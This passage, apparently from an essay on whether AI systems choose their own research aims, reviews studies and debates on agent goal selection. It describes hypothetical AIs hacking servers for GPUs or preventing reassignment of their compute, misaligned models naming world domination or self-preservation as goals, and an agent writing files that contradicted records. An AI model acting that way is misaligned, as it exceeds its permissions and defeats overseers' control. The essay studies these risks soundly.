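Another prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," came closer to asking for judgement. In runs by nine of the models, 59% of agents mentioned at least one piece of unfinished business, but only 3.1% worked on one. About a third wrote that they needed an instruction. So these models could often recognise that something needed attention without making it their aim. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran only with this prompt, worked on unfinished business in 87% of its runs, though in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted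 the records.

Most of the models were small or more than a year old, so the study is weak evidence of what the strongest systems of late 2026 would do. Inaction also doesn't show that a model lacks preferences. An employee who notices a missing signature may leave it alone because signing isn't their job.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people. The experimenters supplied the task and let each participant choose which goals to practise. People explored gradually, and different people chose different goals. Most models either kept using one solution they had found or performed surprisingly poorly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. If models choose research directions in the same way, many copies of one model might propose roughly the same research programme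 unless someone gives them different starting points.

### What choosing a direction could show

The term "self-directed" could apply to any of these systems and covers several kinds of behaviour. The table uses the example of a system that starts out working on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

| Behaviour | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sub-questions | Picking a lemma about influence to prove next | An estimate of how much each lemma would help |
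| Ranking aims | Deciding that a different conjecture deserves the time more | Some measure of what each aim is worth |
| Keeping an aim | Steering towards the conjecture in a later session about something else | An aim that doesn't depend on the prompt |
| Seeking the means | Looking for more computing time when the budget runs out | Treating its own resources as something it can change |

Choosing sub-questions doesn't imply ranking aims, for a reason that is easy to see in numbers. Suppose two lemmas take the same effort, and the system values each one like this:

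value of a lemma = chance of proving it × rise in the chance of reaching the aim × value of the aim

The system has a 0.5 chance of proving lemma K, which would raise its chance of proving the conjecture from 0.1 to 0.3. It has a 0.2 chance of proving lemma M, which would raise its chance of proving the conjecture from 0.1 to 0.8. If V is the value of the conjecture, K is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × V = 0.10V and M is worth 0.2 × 0.7 × V = 0.14V. M is worth more for any positive V, so the system can rank its lemmas well without judging whether the conjecture deserves the effort.

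Suppose lemma N serves a different conjecture, of value W, and the same calculation gives 0.20W. N is better than M only if W exceeds 0.7V, so to choose between them the system needs an estimate of how the two conjectures compare in value. It could get that from a user or from what experts have written, so a system that ranks aims may be using someone else's ranking.

A system's ranking of questions may also last only as long as the conversation. The system could argue today that number theory matters most and tomorrow, after a different prompt, that topology does. Even a system that kept an aim permanently might not look for new means of pursuing it, just as a mathematician may care about one problem for decades without ever applying for a grant.

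A system can show one of these behaviours without the others, though. For example, a system with no lasting aims might still seek more computing time to finish its current task, and that alone could be dangerous.

### A goal held everywhere or supplied by the context

In the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Matt distinguishes a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context from a system that can pursue goals capably but whose goal, if it has one, depends on the context. He thinks high capability implies the ability to pursue goals but not a fixed goal, which is more obviously dangerous. The other participant thinks context-dependent goals are unstable, because a capable system would change them when it reflected on them.

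They discuss an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning project. Both agree that it must set objectives, break them down, plan and revise. Matt asks whether it could do all this without seeing a reason to hack into a server for more GPUs, the chips used for training AI models.

Matt is describing a system that has learned research habits from people and combines them in new ways, not a planner with a rule against hacking, as his partner first assumes. It might understand how to take over a server without ever using that knowledge in its planning. A system that plans in one area needn't plan in every other. It could, for example, choose chess moves by looking ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it had heard.

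The partner answers that researchers constantly notice that they lack something, work out how to get it, and use it to plan further. A system that has practised this in thousands of different situations has probably learned it in a general form. The partner also claims that any really novel six-month project contains more than ten steps that differ more from the training data than getting GPUs does. If the system can manage those steps, it would be odd for it not to generalise to getting GPUs. Matt had no refutation, though both recognised that nobody had defined "different" precisely.

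This is a better argument for spreading than the comparison with red and blue cars, because it is specific about which skill would carry over. A prover that looks for another route when it lacks a lemma could do the same when it lacks computing time. But the partner's argument is stronger about ability than about inclination. Training rewards finding a missing lemma, but it may never reward taking somebody's server and may punish it. The pair eventually agreed that they should discuss inclination.

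Matt uses "context-dependent" both for goals that change with the prompt and for goals that guide only some of a system's actions. Only the second kind of context-dependence would keep the system away from the server, because a system whose goal came entirely from the prompt could still take the GPUs to achieve it, then drop the goal when the session ended.

The claim about instability applies best to a system that cares what happens after the session. Suppose a user asks a system to prove a conjecture on Monday and plans to reassign its computers to another project on Tuesday. The system has a reason on Monday to prevent the reassignment if it wants the conjecture proved eventually, but not if it only tries to make good progress during Monday's session, however long it reflects.

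### Whether machines could decide what matters

Kozachek and Srivastava's agents often identified what needed doing and then waited for permission. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, would similarly have people decide what matters in mathematics. He accepts that AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but argues that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". He calls this point categorical and adds that people aren't competing to stay ahead of AI, even at proposing good questions.

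Braverman's claim is about authority. A model might predict perfectly what number theorists will value without gaining any right to decide it, just as someone who forecast every election correctly for fifty years would still have only one vote. Better models can't refute this claim, but Braverman also gives no reason to think that a model would choose questions badly or would need aims of its own to choose them well.

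In *Mathematicians*, the Fields medallist Michael Freedman (2026) advises people to leave loose ends to AI, concentrate on the hardest problems and turn them into useful variants. If an AI solves a problem outright, he says, the problem wasn't hard enough. This division of labour depends on the models' ability, so it will shift each time they improve.

Freedman also recalls that the cryptographer Adi Shamir stopped working on P versus NP because he realised he had no test to distinguish working on it from doing nothing. That is a good reason to drop a problem, and it doesn't require judging how much a solution would be worth.

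Braverman thinks that mathematicians used to avoid arguing about value because difficulty largely determined which work was valued. A lemma mattered if it helped towards an established goal. Now that machines can produce proofs easily, he argues, mathematicians have to say openly what they care about and change what they reward. He compares this with alchemy, where nobody would object if appraisers lowered the price of gold soon after someone learned to make it.

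Braverman's view is in some tension with that of Gowers, who holds that interest depends on objective features of how a statement fits into mathematics. If Gowers is right, mathematicians can be wrong about what is interesting, and a machine could correct them. Braverman could reply that mathematicians would still have to accept the correction. Braverman's "us" also includes people who disagree a great deal, so someone has to decide whose values count before a machine could help.

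The authority to decide what matters also doesn't include the authority to decide who may pursue a question. When the Association for Human Mathematics complained that nobody had asked for OpenAI's work, Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those bizarre identities. Ramanujan didn't need permission to choose his questions, though he couldn't make other people care about the answers.

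People can hand the choice of research problems to AI models without meaning to. Leech and colleagues assessed OpenAI's October release partly by how many of the "top 500" open problems it solved, which was 90. AI models had ranked those problems. If funders and students start to consult such lists, the models will influence which problems people work on, whether or not any model has that goal.

### Telling agency from prompted imitation

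Asking a system about its aims is the easiest test of them, but one of the weakest. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that some models made misaligned by fine-tuning answered world domination or self-preservation when asked what goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them. The models' descriptions of themselves changed when later training realigned them. Such answers may reflect how a model currently tends to behave, but they don't show that it has an aim it would protect.

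Continuing a project doesn't show that a system has an aim, either. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers interrupted agents in household, science and shopping simulations and replaced the task description with "xxxx", but left everything else unchanged, including the record of what the agent had done so far. The agents often kept acting. An aim that survived the change could explain this, but so could a tendency to continue whatever the record seemed to be leading up to.

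Szeider's agents had the same kind of help, since each received its own note at the start of every cycle. An experimenter could swap two agents' notes and memories halfway through. If the agent that had been studying ant colonies readily took up the other's project, its aim had come from the notes. If it kept returning to ant colonies, something in the model favoured them. That could still be a stored value, so the next step would be a devaluation test, such as showing the agent that its algorithm could never beat an existing one.

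If a mathematical system chooses directions by prompted imitation, it should propose ones that experts already recommend, its proposals should change with the wording of the prompt, and it should stop when the harness stops prompting it for more. Improving a known bound or moving to a related famous problem would fit this explanation well, so PSI's run is weak evidence for anything beyond choosing sub-questions.

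Suppose a system kept returning to an unfashionable question in separate sessions with no shared memory, accepted lower scores on its assigned work to make progress on it, and gave it up once the question was no longer useful. That behavior would be harder to explain without supposing that the system valued a future outcome. Showing that it also sought the means to pursue the question would require putting obstacles in its way. An experimenter could cut off the computing time it was using for the question, see whether it looked for another source, and then cut off that source too. The same cuts during an assigned problem would serve as a control, because a system that looks for computing time only during assigned tasks may just be good at finishing tasks.
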